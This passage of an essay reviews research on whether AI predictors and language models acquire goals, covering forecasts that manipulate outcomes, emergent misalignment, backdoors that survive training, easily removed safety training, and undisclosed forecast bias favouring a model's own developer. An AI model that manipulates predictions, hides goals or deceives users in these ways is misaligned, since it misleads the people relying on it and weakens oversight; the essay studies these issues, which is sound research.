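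Hudson proposes using two predictors and subtracting each one's score from the other's. Steering the owner towards a predictable press then helps both predictors equally, so neither gains. He proves that if both know the true probabilities, this makes it possible to choose the owner's preferred action every time, and that no symmetric scoring rule can do so unless it is zero-sum.

Hudson tested the idea on small networks in an environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, training them with the second term of the derivative included. Networks trained with an ordinary score became more accurate about the actions that the simulated owner took but less accurate about the others, and the owner's results stopped improving early. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy and the owner's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it.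 Hudson acknowledges that the method still needs testing in more realistic environments, and that predictors with different information may not satisfy his assumptions.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, proposes a test for language models. Researchers would tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They would look for a bias towards simple experiments, whose results are easy to predict. They would then repeat the test after telling the model that they will ignore its answer. If the bias appeared only when the researchers said they would try to follow the answer, that would suggest the model was choosing its predictions for their effects.

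But the model might not treat what the researchers told it as true, or it might correctly predict that people prefer simple experiments when a machine suggests them. A similar test could use hundreds of imaginary banks, some more predictable if they fail and others more predictable if they survive. The results would then distinguish a general preference for failure from a preference for predictability.

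### Whether the pressure amounts to a goal

Rewarding a predictor for the effects of its forecasts changes its training objective, or at least what counts towards it, but the predictor doesn't necessarily pursue that objective. In the prisoner's dilemma test, each policy was a single number that determined the agent's probability of defecting. One number can't represent the future, let alone a preference about it, yet selection pushed the number to a value that improved later rewards. Similarly, a predictor could learn to publish high risk estimates for shaky banks merely out of habit.

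If a predictor has a detailed world model and can search, the same training could teach it to work out what each forecast would cause and publish the one that leads to the most predictable events. This would be a preference about how the world turns out, so the predictor would now have a goal. Nobody would have intended that goal at any stage of its development, which should worry people who think dangerous goals arise only when programmers build them in.

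This shows that a predictor trained for accuracy won't necessarily be goal-free. Developers may still be able to train a goal-free predictor, as long as they don't reward or select predictors for the effects of their forecasts. Bengio's requirement of consequence-invariance already forbids such reward and selection.

Even then, a predictor that looks for the forecast with the lowest expected loss would do as well on recorded data as one that reports what it expects. The two might differ only once people act on their forecasts. Ruling out the first kind still depends on arguments like porby's.

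A goal-free predictor could still ruin the bank. If the editor asks it for a single number to publish, 20% and 98% would be equally accurate once published, and a predictor with no preference about the world has no reason to avoid 98%. The editor could instead ask what would happen after each announcement. The predictor would give a risk of 20% if the newspaper publishes 20% and 98% if it publishes 98%. The editor, who wants the bank to survive, could then choose to publish 20%.

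## When in training a language model acquires its goals

Developers train language models first to predict text and then to act as assistants or agents, roughly as the add-later claim describes. If the built-in claim were true, this order shouldn't work, so language models are the closest thing to a real test of that claim. The test is imperfect because developers usually try to add honesty or helpfulness rather than a goal like making paperclips.

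The share of training that comes late also matters, because a goal that takes half of all the training to add is hardly an afterthought.

### The share of training after pretraining

In 2022, the late stages of training used very little of the training budget. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) cites two papers from that year in which fine-tuning used between 0.1% and 1.6% of it. Academic experiments still have similar proportions. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) learned from about 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in the first stage of post-training.

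Reinforcement learning has increased the share of computation that the largest companies use after pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues say in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) that AI labs already use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, which would put the share near half. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, the coding company Cursor used more than half for its model Composer 1.5. Analysts at SemiAnalysis claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from later training alone. These accounts come mostly from outsiders, and companies seldom publish how they divide computation between pretraining and later training.

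Reinforcement learning's share of training also depends on whether one counts calculations or cost. The research organisation Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's top speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining, because the model has to write out its attempts during reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning that performs as many calculations as pretraining would take twice as long on the same chips and account for two-thirds of the combined cost.

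Neither figure measures influence on the finished model. In pretraining, a document of 10,000 tokens gives the network 10,000 small corrections. In reinforcement learning, an equally long attempt at a programming task may produce only one pass-or-fail mark. Reinforcement learning could therefore use half of the computation and account for much less than half of what the model learns.

The growth of reinforcement learning counts against the built-in claim by making it more plausible that a model could acquire strong goals late, since late training is no longer a small adjustment. But late training now also takes more computation. If turning a predictor into a capable agent takes as much computation as making the predictor, the second stage is nothing like the short program in the paperclip workshop. Most of this computation presumably goes into skill at mathematics and programming, though,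 and a developer would need that computation whatever the agent's goal was.

### Small additions with large effects

Training a model to behave a certain way can take very little data. For the LIMA project, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to use.

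Betley and colleagues (2025) used a similarly small set of examples to change something closer to a goal than a style of answering is. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't warn the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as a way of writing code.

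Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and researchers have since studied why such a narrow change spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules but found none that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. However, they could use the network's internal activity on questions before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterward.

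*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies the question in an artificial world small enough for the experimenters to control all the pretraining data. Each task had a proper version and a misaligned version. The results suggest that, for tasks that were harder to learn, narrow fine-tuning produced broad misalignment only by drawing on what the model had learned from the misaligned version in pretraining.

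A few thousand examples can probably change a model's behavior so much because they draw on what it has already learned. A model trained on a great deal of fiction and news can predict what a malicious assistant would say on almost any subject, and the examples make it more likely to predict those responses. The workshop machine's one-line utility function similarly relies on the machine's existing predictor.

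However, it is hard to control how late training changes a model's values. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* that values are connected, so training a model in one can change how it behaves on another. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, followed a public model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, through its post-training. Values related to safety grew stronger while the model learned from sample replies, then weaker while it learned from pairs of better and worse replies. The developers may not have intended the weakening. But Sun and colleagues could predict the changes in that second stage fairly well from the data alone, with a correlation of about 0.74, so developers might be able to catch unintended changes before training.

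Pretraining also influences late training, because developers usually build the reward model, which scores replies in post-training, from another pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models and found that they favoured different values, partly because of the models they were built from. A developer who adds values late may therefore also add values that nobody chose.

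### Adding values from the start

Korbak and colleagues tested whether it helps to begin earlier. Their models were tiny, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. A scoring program judged each sentence, for instance by whether it revealed personal details such as phone numbers, and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. The models still learned from the bad sentences, but they learned to associate them with the "bad" tag. Users could then ask for text that follows a "good" tag.

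With tags from the start of training, the model wrote 1.3 pieces of personal information per 1,000 characters. It wrote 1.8 with tags only in the second half of training and 2.3 with tags only in the last tenth. These rates are 1.4 and 1.8 times the first, though Korbak and colleagues describe early tagging as two to three times as effective. The gap was wider when another model searched for prompts that would draw out personal details. After ten rounds of searching, the model tagged from the start did only as badly as a model tagged late did after the first round.

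Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used more elaborate methods on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm, turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and added moral lessons and warning tags. After they gave this model and an ordinary one much the same safety training, both refused nearly all harmful requests.

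The difference appeared after one more round of training, on school mathematics problems. Attacks then succeeded 38.8% of the time against the ordinary model and 8.4% of the time against the other. Maini and colleagues also found that, after the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when warning tags were used in pretraining and about 30% when they were used only in fine-tuning. Merely leaving out harmful text didn't help. A model trained only on the safest pages did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with attacks succeeding 43.8% of the time, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise what it should refuse.

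These comparisons vary both the timing and the quantity of the training data. Maini and colleagues produced 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, far more than anybody puts into a fine-tuning set. Their model may be more robust because it was trained on more of this text, rather than because the training came earlier.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same methods but started them after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Until then, the models read only safe text. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% often produced the most robust model, despite its having seen less of the special material. Starting at 0% worked best when text generation used the warning tags to discard risky continuations. If values had to be present from the first token to take hold, the delayed models should have done worse with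 both kinds of generation.

Tice and colleagues tried to change something more like a goal. They generated two sets of documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, such as one where an AI could avoid being shut down. The AIs behave well in one set and badly in the other. Tice and colleagues added one of the sets to the training of models with 6.9 billion parameters, either throughout, only in the last 50 billion tokens, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. All the models then went through the same post-training. The table gives the share of questions on which each model preferred the misaligned of two actions.

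| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Good AIs, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good AIs, last 50 billion tokens | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good AIs, extra billion at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad AIs, last 50 billion tokens | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad AIs, extra billion at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |

With post-training alone, the models still made misaligned choices 34.9% of the time. Adding documents throughout pretraining lowered that rate by another 22 points. Adding them only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining worked almost as well with about a tenth as many documents, and the 2-point difference is small enough to be noise. The late documents had a larger effect before post-training but lost more of it during post-training.

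The strangest result is in the fifth row, where a model that read about bad AIs throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than one that read no extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early familiarity with bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

Post-training alone might have worked better with more suitable data. Its safety examples mostly concerned users who ask for something harmful, while the questions were about AIs that deceive people or seek power. OLMo-3 7B, a public model of similar size whose training included none of these documents, also chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time. Its training differed in many other ways, but its score suggests that a model can score low without special pretraining.

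Minder and colleagues controlled for quantity more carefully. They inserted a short comment into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an AI assistant reflects on the text in light of a written set of principles. They trained one model on these comments throughout pretraining, and another on the same comments only in the final stage before post-training. They then gave the models moral dilemmas that the principles didn't directly cover.

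In models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the early comments lowered the rate of risky choices by about 4 points more than the late ones. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the difference was 19 points, and the late comments did not help on these dilemmas. The models given early comments also ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. The late comments worked at least as well as the early ones at making models resist attempts to trick them into helping with something harmful.

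The model learned values early in training, but whether it applied them to the dilemmas depended largely on post-training. When Minder and colleagues replaced replies written in the style of the comments with ordinary sample replies, most of the early model's advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. In another test, they removed from the post-training data every example that cited a particular principle. The early model still cited that principle 21% as often as before, on average, while a model trained without the comments never did.

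Tice and colleagues found that starting late works nearly as well as starting early, but Minder and colleagues found that it is useless on the hardest test. Differences between the tests may explain this. Many of the documents that Tice and colleagues wrote describe almost the same situations as their questions, and even their held-out questions are about similar risks. The dilemmas that Minder and colleagues used were less like anything in the comments. Late training may teach a model how to act in situations like those it has seen, while early training may help it apply the lesson elsewhere. But both teams trained only a few large models, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the disagreement.

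### How long late changes last

A goal that disappears with further training would be a poor foundation for a maximiser. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises evidence that the safety training of language models is shallow in this way. Training on as few as ten hostile examples can undo it. Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that would normally refuse may comply if somebody gets it past those tokens. Experimenters can also switch refusals off by removing a single direction from the network's internal activity.

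*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a general explanation, which it calls elasticity. A language model can compress text by giving likely passages short codes, so its compression rate on a dataset measures how well it fits that data. The paper argues that when further training disturbs a model, the model's fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset. If the pretraining dataset were 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning dataset, the disturbance would damage what the model learned in fine-tuning about 1,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining, and the model would move back towards its behaviour before fine-tuning.

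In the experiments, the effect grew with the size of the model and of its pretraining data. However, the theory relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and cost kept the experimenters from checking elasticity over the whole course of training. If the explanation is right, the amount of training also matters more than its order, so a company that uses half its computation for late training might produce much more durable changes than one that fine-tunes on 1,000 examples.

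Minder and colleagues measured this kind of damage directly. They took models that had finished post-training and trained them on 60,000 examples about chemistry. On one test of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, whether or not the models had seen the comments early. All the models also did worse on the tests of values, but those that had seen the comments early still scored higher than the others. When Minder and colleagues mixed 3,000 of the old safety examples into the chemistry training, the success rate of attacks stayed at about 2% and scores on the values tests mostly recovered. A developer can therefore preserve a late change with little extra training by repeating some of the examples that taught it.

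Early training doesn't protect a model against everything either. Tice and colleagues found that their documents didn't work as a defence against emergent misalignment. The best defences they know of come later, such as telling the model during the narrow training that it is supposed to misbehave there, which makes it less likely to misbehave elsewhere.

Some changes made late in training last very well. *Beyond Safe Data* notes that backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains some trigger, have survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against attacks. Hubinger and colleagues, who showed this in a 2024 experiment, added the backdoors after pretraining. Later training may have left them intact because it rarely included the trigger, so the hidden behaviour was rarely corrected. A paperclip goal that affected behaviour only in a factory might survive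 training on chemistry for the same reason.

### The distance from a maximiser

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the Olmo work, defines values as general considerations that influence a model's replies, and gives playfulness and sensitivity about mental health as examples. A model has many values at once, and which one most influences its reply depends on the question, so none of these models resembles a machine that maximises one chosen quantity.

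Such values can affect answers without anyone noticing. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a user who is considering investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly failed to tell the user about this influence. A preference that distorts forecasts is troubling in a machine people use as a predictor. But a machine that wanted above all to maximise investment in Anthropic would do much more than lower a probability estimate.

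The experiments on timing also can't distinguish a maximiser from a model with a mild preference. Most of them measure which of two actions a model chooses or how often it refuses a request. Someone who slightly prefers honesty and someone who would sacrifice everything for it could give the same answers. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to vary how much they must give up. An agent with ordinary values might give up an hour of factory time for its first thousand paperclips but not for its billionth thousand, whereas a paperclip maximiser would give up as much for the last thousand as for the first.

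The models that Tice and colleagues trained are also too small to use tools or carry out long tasks, so their answers show which option they would pick but not whether they could bring it about. None of the models trained on the documents or the comments went through the heavy reinforcement learning that companies now use. Minder and colleagues list as an open problem whether the values they put in early would survive such training.

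### Possible, cheap or reliable

LIMA and emergent misalignment are strong evidence against the claim that the kind of values a language model has must be built in throughout its development. The people who pretrained GPT-4o were not preparing it to sabotage users' code, but 6,000 examples were enough to make it do that and to make it hostile on other subjects. This result shows what people can build, and it doesn't automatically extend to a machine that plans for years around a single quantity.

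The late changes also took little training. The extra documents that took Tice and colleagues' model from 34.9% to 15.2% made up less than 0.1% of its training tokens. Reinforcement learning on the scale that companies now use takes much more, but an agent whose developers had thought about its goal from the beginning would need it just as much.

The evidence for starting early is about reliability. The Korbak, Maini and Minder teams each found that early training made some desired behaviour more consistent or harder to remove, while the Sam and Tice teams found cases where starting later worked as well or nearly as well. Even the most favourable of these results falls far short of showing that a goal must be built in throughout development. Minder and colleagues added about half a percent to the training text without changing the network or the training procedure, and they did not have to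 design the memory or the planning around truthfulness.

Reliability also matters more to some builders than to others. A company that wants an assistant to stay honest in unforeseen situations has good reason to start training for honesty early. Someone who wants a model to pursue a crude goal can train a finished model toward it, test the result, and retrain whenever the goal weakens.

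## Whether pretrained language models have goals of their own

The claim that a language model can be given a goal late in training assumes that the base model has no goals that would interfere. Porby's argument is a reason to expect this, but it only concerns what training favours. Researchers can also examine base models directly.

Suppose someone suspects that a base model wants there to be more paperclips. If the model continues a story about a paperclip manufacturer by having him open a second factory, this is no evidence, because many authors would do the same. The suspicion would be more reasonable if paperclip factories also kept appearing when the model continued recipes, court reports and football results.

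The evidence would be even better if the model gave up accuracy to get more paperclips. For example, in a text where a fair coin decides whether a paperclip factory opens, the model might give a probability of 80% to whichever side opens it, even when the sides are swapped. Its average log loss on the coin would be 0.92, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each side 50%. Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because authors decide how coins land in fiction, and an accurate predictor of stories might favour the side that makes a better plot.

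### A coin toss between two tasks

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, ran a similar test at Anthropic. In their prompts, a user says he will toss a coin to decide which of two tasks to request, and the text stops just before he reports the result. In one prompt, heads meant calculating the odds of a dice roll and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the prompt, it favoured the side of the coin that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

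*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the test on 13 pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. It combined ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones, and for each combination varied which task came first and which was assigned heads, so that any preference for the word "heads" would cancel out. The base models showed almost no bias at any size, except that the largest, Qwen 2.5 72B, slightly favoured the harmless tasks. Most of the post-trained models also favoured the harmless tasks, but by varying amounts. Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmless side about 54%, and Qwen 2.5 14B gave it about 83%.

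Nguyen tested each stage of training for OLMo, a public model. The bias appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse chat replies. It never appeared in a parallel version trained on pairs of better and worse reasoning. In other models, fine-tuning on the kind of bad advice that causes emergent misalignment weakened the bias and sometimes reversed it, although the users in that data made only ordinary requests. The bias therefore seems to come from what the model has learned about the assistant's character, even though the next word in the test is the user's.

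These results show that base models don't share the assistant's preference for harmless work, but there was little reason to think they would. A base model that wanted text to be easy to predict might still treat this coin as fair. Researchers could test for that goal by having heads lead to someone reciting the alphabet a hundred times and tails lead to a page of random digits. They could test for self-preservation by having the coin decide whether a company deletes the model.

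### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so a perfect score is 0.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's calibration error on multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the calibration of six newer models on the same kind of question.

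| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but less calibrated. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22, and about five-sixths of the rise remained when the post-trained models answered without the chat format. However, base models are well calibrated only in the probabilities they give to words. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had them write their confidence as a percentage, their calibration errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.52.

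Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to open-ended questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers meant "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated by this measure when they answered briefly, while many post-trained models were overconfident.

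Their explanation is that pretraining removes errors that are easy to fix. If a model gives each answer in a group a 70% chance of being right, but only 60% are, it can reduce its log loss by lowering its confidence to 60%, as with the forecasts of press jams. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Training on log loss should therefore make such adjustments if the model can predict its likely answer. Training on people's preferences doesn't penalise overconfidence in the same way. In one family of models, the version trained on preferences was much worse calibrated than the base model or a version trained only on sample replies.

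But training on sample replies can cause overconfidence too, as *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found in several models. Label smoothing, which stops training from pushing the model towards complete certainty about each word, reduced the problem with almost no loss of accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes another cause. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training for high scores rewards confident guesses.

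None of these causes requires the model to have a goal. Base models lose calibration even without further training if they reason step by step through mathematics problems before answering. They become underconfident, because their most common answer is nearly always right but makes up only a modest share of the 50 samples. A model with a goal should make errors that favour a particular outcome, as Sonnet 4.5 did with the coin, whereas an overconfident model overstates the probability of whatever answer it already favours.

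Good calibration does not prove that a base model has no goal. If a model shifted its forecasts by 30 percentage points on one question in a thousand, this would add at most 0.0003 to its calibration error. Exam questions also give a predictor little reason to distort its answers, because an answer about the boiling point of ethanol, for example, has little effect on events. The measurements mainly rule out a base model that distorts its forecasts often and on many subjects.

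### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for goals inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying how it writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings for the second line before it wrote any of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

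Claude 3.5 Haiku is a post-trained assistant, so the experiment doesn't show that base models plan. But pretraining alone could plausibly teach a model to do this, because human poets choose the middle of a line to suit its end. Write r for a possible rhyme word. The probability of the next word w is then

P(w) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(w | r)

Suppose 60% of such lines end in "rabbit" and 40% in "habit", and the next word is "starving" in 10% of the "rabbit" lines and 1% of the "habit" lines. The probability of "starving" is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 6.4%. A predictor can get this right only by taking the possible endings into account, but it doesn't need to prefer either of them.

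Evidence on how common planning is in open models is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used small classifiers to predict the rhyme word from a model's activity at the end of the first line. Within the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest model tested showed a clear sign of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed their rhyme when the activity linked to a different rhyme was strengthened. These models represented the rhyme early and later produced it, but they didn't choose the words in between to lead up to it.

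The target of this kind of planning is a word in a poem, and it changes with the poem, so even full planning wouldn't be a preference about the world. A planned rhyme would be stronger evidence of such a preference if the model steered unrelated texts towards the same word, or if it chose words for their effect on what readers do. The experiments do show that a language model can represent a future result and use it to shape the steps leading to it, an ability that an agent with goals would also need.

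### What is underneath the characters

A language model can write a character who wants something, but it is harder to tell whether the network that produces the character also wants something. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) recounts how Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed janus's idea of a simulator in 2023. They described a chatbot as playing a role, and used a game of twenty questions as one example. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

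This example fits base models better than it fits newer assistants. G. and Lindsey asked base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B to do things like think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each request. The base model's choices varied widely, while the post-trained model kept returning to the same few. The post-trained model also seemed to have made its choice before it began to write. When G. and Lindsey altered the stored activity from the user's request to match a different topic, the model could wrongly report that someone else had written the start of its answer.

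G. and Lindsey also found that post-trained models had three to four times lower entropy when continuing their own replies than when reading text from elsewhere. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. The base model had nearly the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. They take this as a sign that post-training moves a model from simulating a character towards acting as one.

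A predictor could steer its own text better if it could distinguish that text from other text. The base model shows no sign of making this distinction, which is modest evidence that it isn't steering. However, entropy is an indirect measure of this ability, and a model could influence a text without identifying it as its own.

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a more recent version of the simulator view, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one example, they asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal. Claude finished the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. They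 think the network produced a likely secret for an AI character, based on the stories in its training data.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of post-trained models that corresponds to being the assistant. When the experimenters shifted the activity of two base models in that direction, the models tended to write as helpful human characters. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant largely out of characters that the model learned in pretraining.

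The persona selection model leaves open whether anything in the network besides its personas has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of answers. In the "operating system" view, the network is like a computer running a simulation, and only the characters in the simulation want anything. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop doing so.

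The "router" view falls between these. It holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and the network can play both Alice, who knows what happened up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The network could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so the system deceives its users even though neither character lies. Someone who had studied only the characters' motives would miss the deception.

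Marks and colleagues point out that post-trained models mostly behave like base models outside conversations. When they left out the usual chat format and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file. An alien agent with its own aims would probably show some sign of them in such cases. But Sonnet 4.5 did show a preference in the coin test, which is also outside the assistant's part of a conversation.

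That result counts against the strictest version of the operating system view, in which a post-trained model is still purely a predictor. Its defenders can reply that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters while the network itself still has no goals. Nguyen thinks his results fit both this reply and the idea that post-training has given the predictor itself preferences, which would make the character and the predictor hard to separate. Janus, who popularised the simulator view, has since described Claude 3 Opus in the second way. Nguyen suggests training models to play other characters to see whether the bias follows each character. Another account, from a LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, separates the part of the network that simulates authors from additional circuitry that selects what kind of author to simulate.

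Each view can explain nearly every result after the fact, which is a weakness of the whole debate. Marks and colleagues accept that their observations do little to decide between the views. They also expect that much heavier post-training could create goals that belong to no character, since programs that learn Go from scratch become good at winning without imitating a human character.

This debate is almost entirely about post-trained models. In a footnote, Marks and colleagues mention the view that a base model is already an agent that operates a predictor for its own ends, but they call this view especially extreme. The evidence supports their decision to treat base models as the simpler case. But a base model that behaved as a perfect predictor because it wanted to avoid retraining would produce the same results in all these tests as one without goals.

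### Stronger models and newer training text

The tests also cover a limited range of models. Most of the open ones have fewer than 75 billion parameters, and G. and Lindsey note that theirs are well behind the most capable systems. Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between accuracy and calibration among base models, which is mildly reassuring about larger ones. But signs of planning became clearer in larger models, and larger post-trained models were better at recognising their own text. A much stronger base model might recognise a coin test as a test, or develop other abilities that the tested ones lack, including the general-purpose internal optimiser that porby considers the most likely way for his argument to fail.

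Another difficulty is that base models no longer learn only from human writing. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, lists synthetic datasets among the usual sources of pretraining text, along with web pages, textbooks and code. Developers sometimes add a late stage of pretraining on more specialised text. Web pages now include a lot of writing by and about AI assistants, and Marks and colleagues think that information about earlier chatbots already influences how new ones behave.

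A model trained on such text could acquire some of an assistant's preferences before post-training begins. When Tice and colleagues added documents about AIs to pretraining, their base models changed which actions they chose. Such text might also explain why the largest Qwen base model slightly favoured harmless tasks, though nobody has shown that it does. Researchers could check by training one base model only on text from before chatbots became common and another on the same amount of recent text, then giving both the coin test. If only the second favoured the harmless task, its preference would have come from the data, which would be consistent with porby's argument.
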